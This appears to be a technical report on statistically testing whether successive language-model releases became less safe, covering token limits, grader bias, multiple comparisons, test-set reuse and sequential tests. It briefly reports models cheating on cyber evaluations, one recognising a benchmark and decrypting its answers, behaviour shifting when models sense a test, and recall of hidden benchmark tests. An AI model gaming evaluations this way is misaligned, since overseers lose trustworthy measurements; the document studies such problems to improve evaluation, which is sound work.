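A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to measure what a determined user could do with a model, but the score also depends on the tools, prompts and number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computation changes how capable agents appear and how difficult the tasks they can solve are. In joint work with the security company Irregular, it concluded that measuring the hacking ability of recent models requires large token budgets.

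Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts with a limit of one million tokens and in 40% with a limit of ten million. For the same total number of tokens, the developer can make 1,000 short attempts, which would give an interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%, or 100 long ones, which would give about 30% to 50%. The long attempts give a much wider interval, but one that is far more relevant to an attacker who can use ten million tokens.

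A token limit can also create a false difference between versions. If a new version is as capable as the old one but reasons at greater length, the limit will cut off more of its attempts and lower its score. Testing both versions at several token limits would reveal this. If a version's score is still rising at the largest limit, the developer has found only a lower bound on what that version can do.

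As with red-teaming, a low score is hard to interpret unless the developer has run the same test on a model known to have the capability. Kaur observes that developers often build such a model but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on it.

Capability scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a run that reaches the goal by a shortcut does not prove that the model has the skill being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. More runs would only have made the estimate of the inflated score more precise.

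### Prompts that differ from real requests

A harmful-response rate is an average over a particular set of prompts. If an update raises the rate from 1% to 5% in languages other than English and leaves English unchanged, the rate measured on a set that is 90% English will rise from 1% to 1.4%. If half of real requests are in other languages, the rate in actual use will rise from 1% to 3%.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This shows only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, replays past user conversations with the new model,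 partly to make the test harder for the model to recognise.

Attackers choose their prompts and keep trying. If a harmful request works 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In Gray Swan's red-teaming competition, less than 3% of attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants succeeded at least once. A developer who publishes only the success rate per attempt leaves out the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds, which matters more if a single success can do serious damage.

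Attackers also look for the wording that works best, which the average over a fixed set of prompts barely reflects. Suppose an update halves the harmful-response rate on 1,000 test prompts from 1% to 0.5%, but one unusual wording now gets a harmful response half the time. Adding that wording to the set would raise the average by only 0.05 percentage points. The model would still look much safer, although an attacker who found the wording would need only about two attempts. Finding such a weakness requires a search, and a search is strong evidence only if it succeeds far more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

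### Can a biased metric still track change?

A developer comparing versions may not need to know the true rate. If the test is wrong by the same amount for both versions, the error cancels:

measured change = true change + (bias of new version − bias of old version)

If a grader's two error rates stay the same, the measured change equals J times the true change. In the worked case, J is 0.89, so a true rise of 0.1 points appears as a rise of 0.089 points. The test needs more runs to detect this smaller change, but on average the measured change is in the right direction. This is a good reason to keep the prompts, grader and token limits fixed, and not to abandon a metric just because it is biased.

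The bias has to be very stable, however. In the worked case, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.09% would look the same as a doubling of real harm. This could happen if an update changed the style of the model's refusals and the grader misread slightly more of them. Detecting a shift that small would take about 160,000 human-labelled harmless responses per version, nearly as many as the runs. Checking every flagged response avoids this problem by removing the false positives from both versions.

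Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on exam answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of two model graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with J at 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

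Correcting both models with one shared set of human labels increased the error and put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. A different method correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. It starts from each model's human-labelled average and refines it with the grader's verdicts on the other responses, giving a poor grader little weight. This method needs new human labels for every version.

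In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the graders' J did not differ significantly between them, but Gemma still scored about 4 points lower on the raw verdicts. Finding no significant change in the grader is therefore weak evidence that the bias has cancelled, just as finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety.

Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, and Fiedler measured correct answers, not harmful ones. Two versions of one model probably write more alike, so grader bias should be more stable when a model is compressed or lightly fine-tuned. Awareness bias changed even between neighbouring versions in peralice's test, where the added line lowered the cheating rate by 4 points for Fable 5.1 and by 27 for Fable 5.2. The bias from token limits also seems to vary between models, since AISI found that raising the limits changes how fast the best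 models appear to improve.

The stable-bias argument is therefore reasonable for minor updates but weak for new generations of a model, which are also the updates most likely to bring new dangers. Running both versions side by side on the same machines does not remove this bias, because it comes from how each version interacts with the test.

A developer can allow for a possible shift in the bias by adding it to the margin of error. In the running example, with 3,700 items and a non-inferiority margin of half a point, a new version passes the test if its measured rise is below 0.17 points. If the bias may have shifted by up to 0.2 points in the new version's favour, that version should pass only if it measures slightly better than the old one.

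Beyond a certain point, reducing the bias is a better use of money than adding runs. Suppose the standard error from sampling is 0.2 points and the bias typically shifts by 0.2 points between versions, for a combined uncertainty of 0.28. Going from 3,700 items to 14,800 would reduce the combined uncertainty to 0.22. Halving the typical shift in the bias, for example by having people check the flagged responses, would also reduce it to 0.22, without adding runs.

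## What goes wrong when the same tests are repeated for every release

The sample sizes so far are for one comparison on one metric. The developer in the running example makes 20 comparisons for each of 26 updates a year, or 520 in total, so errors that are rare in any one comparison become routine. Small losses can also add up across updates, and a test set becomes less trustworthy as developers learn from its results.

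### False alarms over 20 metrics

Each of the 20 tests has a 5% chance of showing a rise when there is none. If the tests are independent, a harmless update produces no false alarms with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, and at least one with probability 64%. Over a year of 520 tests, the developer gets about 26 false alarms (5% of 520). If the metrics tend to rise and fall together, the expected total is the same, but the false alarms are concentrated in fewer releases.

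The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (2025) applies it when testing whether a provider has altered a model, because comparing texts on many features would otherwise turn up a difference by chance. With 20 metrics, each test uses a threshold of 0.25%, so a harmless update has at most a 5% chance of causing any false alarm, regardless of how the metrics are related.

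A stricter threshold requires more items. At 0.25%, a rise must exceed 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, so the paired test needs about 8,000 items instead of 3,700. Correcting for all 520 tests in a year raises these requirements to 3.73 standard errors and about 12,500 items. Kotawala found that correcting for 40 comparisons between open models multiplied the required sample by 2.11, close to the factor of about 2.2 for 20 metrics here.

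| Correction | Threshold per test | False alarms a year | Power with 3,700 items | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 26 | 80% | 3,700 |
| 20 metrics | 0.25% | 1.3 | 37% | 8,000 |
| 520 tests | 0.0096% | 0.05 | 11% | 12,500 |

A developer who applies the correction without adding items will miss more real harm. Suppose 26 of the 520 comparisons involve a real rise from 1% to 1.5%. Without a correction, the developer catches about 21 of them and gets 25 false alarms. Correcting for 20 metrics with the same 3,700 items reduces the false alarms to about one, but the developer catches only 10 of the 26 real rises, or 3 if the correction covers the whole year.

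A developer who cannot run 8,000 items per metric would do better to keep the 5% threshold and retest only the flagged metrics, on 3,700 new items. Chance alone would flag a harmless change twice 0.25% of the time, the same rate as with the Bonferroni correction, but the two tests would catch a real rise 64% of the time instead of 37%. In this example the developer would retest about two metrics per release. The items must be new because rerunning the old ones would repeat any bad luck in how they were chosen.

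### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. A developer who can investigate several alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

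p_(k) ≤ k × q / m

and raises an alarm for the k smallest. Here q is the chosen limit, such as 5%. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are larger than 0.05. The limits for these ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the method flags three metrics. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to all 166 tests in the paper, and the 77 with p-values up to 0.0228 remain significant. A Bonferroni correction would have required p-values below 0.0003. The paper notes that the method does not identify which of the 77 findings are false. The method also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which is plausible for metrics that share items and a model.

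Benjamini–Hochberg helps less when an update makes only one metric worse, because the smallest p-value then has to be below q/m, as with Bonferroni. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends q/m as a cautious basis for planning sample sizes. In simulations with yes-or-no scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured an average power of 21% for Bonferroni and 26% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The number of items usually affects power more than the choice of correction.

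### When a version has to pass on every metric

A developer who requires a new version to pass a non-inferiority test on all 20 metrics doesn't need to correct for multiple testing to protect users. This is because a version that is worse by the full margin on one metric has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

Good versions rarely pass every metric. If a version is exactly as good as its predecessor and has an 80% chance of passing on each metric, its chance of passing on all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Raising that to 80% requires a 98.9% chance on each metric, which takes about 9,300 items per metric instead of 3,700. A developer who stayed at 3,700 would block nearly every release and would probably soon start making exceptions.

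### Slow decline

Suppose each of the 26 updates is compared with the version before it, with a margin of half a percentage point. The rule allows the rate to rise by up to 13 points in a year, from 1% to 14%. Medical statisticians use the term bio-creep for the same problem in a series of drugs, where each can be "not much worse" than the last until the newest is much worse than the first.

The actual loss would normally be smaller, since a version that is worse by the full margin passes only 5% of the time. With 3,700 items and a flip rate that stays at 1.5%, the fastest steady decline comes from versions about 0.2 points worse than the last approved one. These pass 44% of the time, so 26 attempts would raise the harmful-response rate by about 2.3 points, to 3.3%. Adding items makes the decline faster, because a more precise test is more likely to pass versions that are worse by less than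 the margin. With 14,800 items, versions 0.25 points worse pass 80% of the time, and 26 attempts would raise the rate by about 5.2 points.

A decline like this happens only if updates consistently tend to make the model less safe. If updates are equally likely to make it safer or less safe, the test stops more of the bad ones, and the rate of unsafe behavior should fall over time. But a developer might repeatedly make a model cheaper to run, or train it to refuse less, and each change could make it slightly less safe.

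Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They simulated a manufacturer proposing a long series of new versions and compared several rules for approving them. They scored each version on the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on one score and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

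In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse. A rule that compared each proposal with the latest approved version approved about nine updates, and both scores fell from 79% to about 72%. When the rule compared each proposal with the first version instead, the scores fell by only about a point.

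Comparing updates with the first version worked badly when the software had improved since then. In another simulation, the proposed updates got better for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The first version scored only 70%, so almost any update could pass. The rule that compared updates with the first version approved about 42 of them and finished at 75%, while the rule that used the latest version finished at 80%.

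Comparing a language model with its first version can also require more test items, up to about 6,200 in the running example, because two versions a year apart will probably have a higher flip rate than two consecutive versions.

### Two policies that limit bad approvals

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failed test. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full significance level without further correction. An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so a series of small losses counts as an error even if each step looked harmless.

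The first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of updates. It uses alpha-investing, a method in which the developer treats the permitted error as a budget. With the settings from the simulations, it works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a budget of 0.2, meaning that it accepts an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 updates.
2. For each new version, it chooses a significance level, such as 0.02, and subtracts this from the budget.
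3. It tests the version at that level against all the earlier approved versions and approves it only if it passes every test.
4. It gets the 0.02 back when that round of tests drops out of the window.
5. If the budget runs out, it cannot approve anything until some of the budget returns.

At 0.02 per version, the budget would run out after ten updates. Spreading it evenly over 15 gives each version a significance level of about 0.013. In the running example, a non-inferiority test at that level needs about 5,600 items for each metric instead of 3,700, and somewhat more if the version has to pass the test against several predecessors. In return, the developer could expect at most one bad approval in 75 updates, or about one in three years.

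Under the second policy, a version that proves better than the best one so far becomes the new benchmark and adds another 0.2 to the budget for that window. Approval alone adds nothing, because a developer could collect any number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions. The policy suits a developer who mainly wants steady improvement and can tolerate an occasional drop.

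Both policies did well in the two simulations described above. They lost about a percentage point when the proposals kept getting worse, and finished at 80% when the proposals went up and down in quality. However, they delayed improvements. When a manufacturer kept retraining on more data, they ended within a percentage point of a rule that approved everything, but they detected an average of 82.5% of ill patients over the whole period, compared with 92.2% under that rule.

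A finite window lets a small rate of bad approvals continue indefinitely, but with an infinite one, the first policy would never recover its budget and approvals would eventually stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. For a model updated 26 times a year, a thorough comparison with much older versions every few months seems a reasonable equivalent.

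Researchers have adapted the error budget to other long series of tests. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when the number of tests isn't known in advance, which a yearly Bonferroni correction cannot do. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses SAFFRON. This method estimates how many of the suspected effects so far were not real, based on the large p-values, and sets the next threshold accordingly.

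### When the population changes

The guarantees hold only if the data come from the same population throughout. When Feng and colleagues tested a case where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the first policy finished at 63%, while the original version, left unchanged, finished at 77%. Their averages over the whole period were closer, at 69% and 71%.

Refusing all updates is not safe either, as Feng (2020) points out in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. A model trained on one month's data to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and never updated, was off by 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars ten years later. An unchanged language model can likewise become less safe if attackers find new jailbreaks.

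Feng's solution runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to using no model, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and pass the case to a human expert. This option lets the method limit the average error even while the population changes, provided the changes are not too abrupt. However, the method needs correctly labelled data from the current population at every step, and it handles only one metric, so a developer with 20 safety metrics could not use it without changes.

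### How a test set wears out

Feng and colleagues tested each version only on patient data collected after the manufacturer had proposed that version. Developers of language models often reuse a fixed set of test items, which makes versions easy to compare but lets the results influence later versions. If a version fails on certain prompts and the developer fixes those failures, the measured failure rate falls by more than the true rate. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test items, because the developer keeps the changes that happened to do well on them.

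Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be to survive this. Their system tests every new version automatically and tells the developer only whether it passed. Leaving aside some refinements, the number of labelled examples is

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated error in the score, δ is the permitted chance of a larger error, and N is the number of different models for which the test set has to give the right answer. The table uses a δ of 0.0001, which means 99.99% reliability.

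| Use of the test set | N | Tolerance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 point | 46,000 |
| 32 models, results withheld | 32 | 1 point | 63,000 |
| 32 models, each result revealed | 2^32 | 1 point | 157,000 |
| 32 models, each result revealed | 2^32 | 5 points | 6,279 |

If the developer learns nothing from the tests, the 32 models do not depend on the test set, and N is 32. If the developer sees each result, the second model can depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on. After H tests there are 2^H possible sequences of passes and failures, and the test set has to be accurate for every model that any of them could have led to. Only the logarithm of 2^H enters the formula, so each further test adds the same number of labels, about 3,500 at one-point tolerance. Using a new test set for each of the 32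 models would take about 2 million labels.

These sample sizes are larger than those in the running example because they are calculated for much higher reliability and without assuming how variable the scores are. In the running example, a non-inferiority test would need about 8,400 items to keep the chance of wrongly passing any of 26 versions below 5% if the developer never saw the results, and about 28,000 if it saw whether each version passed.

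The developer needs a new test set after running the planned number of tests. Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer test items, for tests that versions rarely pass. As long as every version fails, there is only one possible sequence of results, so the smaller sample is enough, but the developer must replace the test set after the first pass. For routine safety tests, which most versions pass, the developer could instead replace the set after the first failure. With 8,400 items, an equally good version fails about one time in five, so the developer would need roughly five new sets a year for each metric. Developers can use the old sets for training and debugging.

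Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels further by labelling only the examples on which the two versions make different predictions. If these are at most 10% of the total, about 2,200 labels per new version are enough for a one-point tolerance. This method works for software that sorts inputs into categories, but two versions of a language model will usually word their answers differently, so a grader has to read the answers to find out whether the scores differ.

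The calculation assumes that developers learn only one pass-or-fail result per version. If all 20 metrics used the same items, 26 releases would produce 520 results, and the requirement at one-point tolerance and 99.99% reliability would rise to nearly 1.9 million labels. Developers who read the failed responses learn even more, and the formula's guarantee does not apply in that case.

### Whether real developers overfit this fast

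The 2^H term is a worst case. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, a later article by Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), acknowledges that the term treats the developer as an adversary trying to exploit the hidden test set. Most developers aren't doing that, and the evidence suggests that ordinary reuse does much less damage.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews studies that collected new test images for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new images, but mostly because they were somewhat different from the originals, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so there are far fewer than 2^H distinct models.

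Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small models to measure the effect of choosing a model by its test score. In each run, they trained 30 models with different settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. The two methods picked equally good models 41% of the time on one image benchmark and 48% on another. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 cases the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

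This is reassuring about a single round of choosing among 30 settings, but a developer who releases often goes through many rounds on the same items. Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings stay fair only if all the models were tuned on the same data. If developers used the test results to adjust the new version but not the old one, the new version has an advantage. Unlike the variation between runs, this advantage goes in one direction, so it does not average out.

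The number of metrics may matter more than the number of releases. A developer who tracks one overall score learns about the test set mainly when a version sets a new record, which limits how much they can learn. With several scores, many more versions can be the best on at least one of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root of the number of versions if there are enough criteria. The number of criteria needed for square-root growth is only a multiple of the logarithm of the number of versions.

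They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt, then combined the rules that got good feedback. When the feedback covered several criteria, the combined rule ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials. When the feedback was a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

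The attack needed at least 2,048 submissions, far more than 26 releases. But a developer may test hundreds of checkpoints before each release, and every test whose result influences the next checkpoint counts as a submission. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The good record of single-score benchmarks is only weak reassurance for a developer who tracks 20 metrics.

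### Leaked test items

Test items can also get into a model's training data, which does more damage than learning from results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test set, with their answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

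When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its rank dropped from first to last of the four. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. But the researchers counted only word-for-word matches, so they probably missed some leaks.

Leakage can change between neighbouring versions, so it can distort comparisons between them. The same paper measured how often a coding agent stated rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 14% of tasks while solving them, and its predecessor Kimi K3 on 2%. When asked to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 52% of tasks and K3 on 9%. An automatic grader made these counts, so they may contain some errors, but the gap is large. Part of any improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro on that benchmark could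 come from recall of the hidden tests.

These are all tests of ability. In a safety test, a model that had seen the prompts in training might refuse those prompts and still comply with similar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models that filter harmful prompts did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, which is consistent with this effect.

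*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways a score can be inflated. Keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, the leaking of the items themselves. The training data may also have included the documents the items were based on, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict, or so many similar items that the model recognises the pattern. An agent can also find the answers during the test, for example on the web.

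The main risk for private safety prompts is probably that they resemble the many requests developers train models to refuse. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues propose that developers decide before the test on changes that should not affect the result, such as new names, numbers or irrelevant details, and report scores on both the original and altered prompts. If a model refuses the original prompts much more often than the altered ones, its score on the originals overstates its safety.

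*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that checks for leaks can find past leaks but cannot show that a test set will stay clean, so the checks have to continue as long as the set is in use. To monitor both leaks and the effects of repeated use, a developer can split the items at random at the start, use one half for routine tests and keep the other sealed. If the harmful-response rate is clearly lower on the routine half, the developer should replace that half. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 1.5% takes about 6,100 items in each half for every metric, and each use of the sealed half makes it less useful for later comparisons.

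## Ways to reach a decision with fewer runs

A developer who fixes the number of runs in advance has to make all of them, even if the first few hundred would have settled the question. A test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s lets the developer check the evidence after every run and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. The developer can also choose which items to run, shorten each run, or use what they know from earlier versions.

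### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test needs two rates to tell apart and two acceptable error rates. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new version gives harmful responses in 1% or 1.5% of runs, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and changes after every run:

- after a harmful response, add ln(0.015/0.010) = 0.405
- after a clean run, subtract ln(0.990/0.985) = 0.00506

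After each run, the developer adds to a running total the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a rate of 1.5% than at 1%. It reports a rise if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and no rise if the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. Otherwise it makes another run.

In the sequential test, a version passes after 308 clean runs in a row, and each harmful response adds 80 to the number of clean runs required. The test raises an alarm after at least seven harmful responses at the very start, or 20 by the time there have been 1,000 clean runs. A fixed test with the same error rates takes about 2,830 runs, while the length of the sequential test depends on the true rate of harmful responses.

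| True harmful-response rate | Average runs, sequential test |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 520 |
| 1% | 1,400 |
| 1.25% | 2,200 |
| 1.5% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 900 |
| 3% | 400 |

The test is slowest when the true rate lies between the two candidate rates, and about one such test in four takes more runs than the fixed-size test. A developer with a firm budget needs to set a maximum number of runs and a rule for what to do if the test reaches it.

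These figures are for comparing one version with a known rate. To compare two versions on the same items, the developer can apply the test to the flips, adding ln(4/3) for each flip from safe to harmful and subtracting ln(3/2) for each flip the other way. With a flip rate of 1.5%, this takes an average of roughly 1,700 items, instead of 3,700, if nothing has changed, and 2,500 if the rate of harmful responses has risen to 1.5%.

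In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Wald's test to check whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a set threshold. The test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to show success rates below the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them.

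Sequential tests save runs compared with fixed tests that allow a few failures, such as a test that allows up to three failures in 773 runs. However, no stopping rule can give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% with fewer than 299 runs, even if none of them fails.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the test to agents whose prompt, tools or model have changed. By the paper's formulas, telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one with error rates of 5% and 10% takes about 54 runs on average, whichever rate is true. A worked example in the paper gives 34 for the lower rate, which doesn't follow from the formulas. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in runs across three scenarios, which is plausible for agents whose pass rates are far from both 80% and 90%, since an agent that never failed would pass after 20 runs.

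Wald's test assumes independent runs in random order. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe engineers testing a nuclear reactor's protection system in batches, one type of accident at a time. The engineers could not stop at the first failure, because that failure might not have come first in a random order. A developer who runs all the election prompts before all the weapons prompts has the same problem. Stopping early also exaggerates the measured change, because an alarm tends to come when the count is high by chance, so the developer should not report the rate at that moment as the model's true rate.

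### Looking at planned times

Large test runs usually produce results in batches. A developer who applies the ordinary 5% threshold after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Group-sequential tests, developed for clinical trials, correct for this with stricter thresholds.

Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts at 4.56 and ends at 2.04, so it rarely stops early. For 80% power, its maximum sample is about 3% larger than a fixed test's, compared with 23% for Pocock's. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a later refinement, alpha spending, which makes the schedule of looks more flexible by allocating the permitted false-alarm rate as data come in.

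*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results for 206 models that process both images and text. Measuring a model's score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the full benchmark. In pairwise comparisons, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2 points.

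In their closest case to a model update, a team replaces its current model only if the new one is at least 2 points better. The test stopped once it had shown such an improvement or one had become unlikely, and it used 63% of the examples on average.

The savings in runs may be smaller or less reliable when measuring a harmful-response rate. Pocock's thresholds rely on the measured difference following a bell curve at every look, but at a rate of 1%, a first batch of 100 runs contains about one harmful response, which is too few for that. The developer could use larger batches or exact calculations on the flips.

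### Looking at any time

An always-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the developer checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping. In the usual construction, the developer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each flip, multiplying the total by 4/3 if the flip is from safe to harmful and by 2/3 if it is from harmful to safe. If the versions are equally safe, both kinds of flip are equally likely, so the bet is fair. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, so raising an alarm when the total reaches 20 dollars keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The earliest possible alarm comes after 11 flips, if all of them are from safe to harmful.

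This freedom reduces power somewhat. In the running example, the bet detects a rise to 1.5% within 3,700 items a little under two thirds of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test. But the developer can keep testing without increasing the false-alarm rate, and will eventually detect the rise. The method therefore suits monitoring with no fixed end better than a release test with a deadline.

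*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that loses less power by starting from a fixed test. After each result, the developer calculates the probability that the completed test would raise an alarm if the remaining data came from two equally good versions, and stops if that probability is high enough. By the same argument about fair games, if the fixed test is planned at a 4% false-alarm rate and the developer stops when this probability reaches 80%, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5% (0.04/0.8). The fixed test then needs about 9% more items than an ordinary test at 5%.

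The choice of always-valid method matters a lot for rare behaviours. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops when the measured violation rate, plus or minus a margin r, lies entirely on one side of a limit:

r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The margin has the same width for a rate near zero as for one near 50%, although rates near zero vary much less. With δ at 5%, a model that never failed would need about 32,300 runs to get below a 1% limit, over 100 times as many as the 299 for a fixed test. A bet designed for low rates would do much better.

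*CELEUS* (2026) combines always-valid intervals with a cheaper model's predictions about ungraded answers. It grades the answers where those predictions are likely to be most wrong, and reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than other methods. It saves grading but not runs, because it needs the tested model's answers to the whole pool before it starts. It would be useful where human reviewers are the bottleneck.

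*CELEUS* adds a margin, which depends only on the pool's size, to draw conclusions about prompts outside the pool. For 3,700 prompts, with half of a 5% error rate reserved for this step, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, far too wide to detect a half-point rise. The developer could still use the method to estimate how often the model fails on those 3,700 prompts.

### Choosing which items to run

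Dropping items that never flip saves runs, but the developer has to identify them in advance. Kübler and colleagues tried this with MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times with a little randomness and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these cut the test by almost half.

They then checked how many real flips the shorter test would have caught. It caught 2,116 of 2,472 flips for a 4-bit version of the model and 1,662 of 1,864 for a version with a compressed KV cache, so it missed 14% and 11%. The shorter test has slightly less power than the full one. The ten screening passes also took about 120,000 runs, and the shorter test saves that many only after 20 or more comparisons. Screening makes sense for a team trying many compressions of one model, but less so for a developer whose baseline changes every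 two weeks.

Dropping prompts that were clean in every screening run is dangerous when the harmful behaviour is rare. If every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response, about 90% of prompts will be clean in all ten screening runs, and dropping them loses about 90% of the information. If instead each prompt always gets the same response, the screening removes every prompt that the old version handled safely. A new version could then fail on any number of those prompts, and the test would not detect it. Dropping prompts that always produce harm is safer, as long as the developer only wants to detect a decline in safety.

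Item-response models, which come from educational testing, choose items more finely. In a common version, a model with ability θ succeeds on an item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The developer estimates a and b from earlier models' results, then picks the items that tell it most about the new model's θ. One run gives information proportional to a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when success and failure are equally likely. For a harmful-response test, P would be the probability of harm and θ a general tendency to comply. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response then gives about a 25th as much information as one with a 50% chance and the same a.

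The selected set measures the general tendency efficiently only if new models differ from old ones in the same way that the old ones differ from each other. Arviv and colleagues point out that methods that select items from past results depend on future models behaving like past ones. Suppose the rise from 1% to 1.5% comes entirely from 100 of the 3,700 prompts, all in one language, which every earlier version refused. Based on the old records, these prompts would seem almost uninformative, so a selected set of 200 might contain none of them.

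*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method also uses old models' records to choose questions, but it gives every question some chance of selection and corrects the estimate for those chances. If a question has a tenth of the usual chance, an unexpected result on it counts ten times as much. The always-valid interval stays correct even when the old records predict badly, though it narrows more slowly. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions completely at random sometimes worked better than the more complex rules.

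A developer could apply this to safety prompts by running all the informative ones and a random tenth of the rest, counting each prompt in that tenth ten times. The average would be right, but the sample could still miss a cluster of new failures in a small topic. So it would be prudent to run the complete set every few months, and whenever an update might have changed the model in a new way.

### Ending agent runs early

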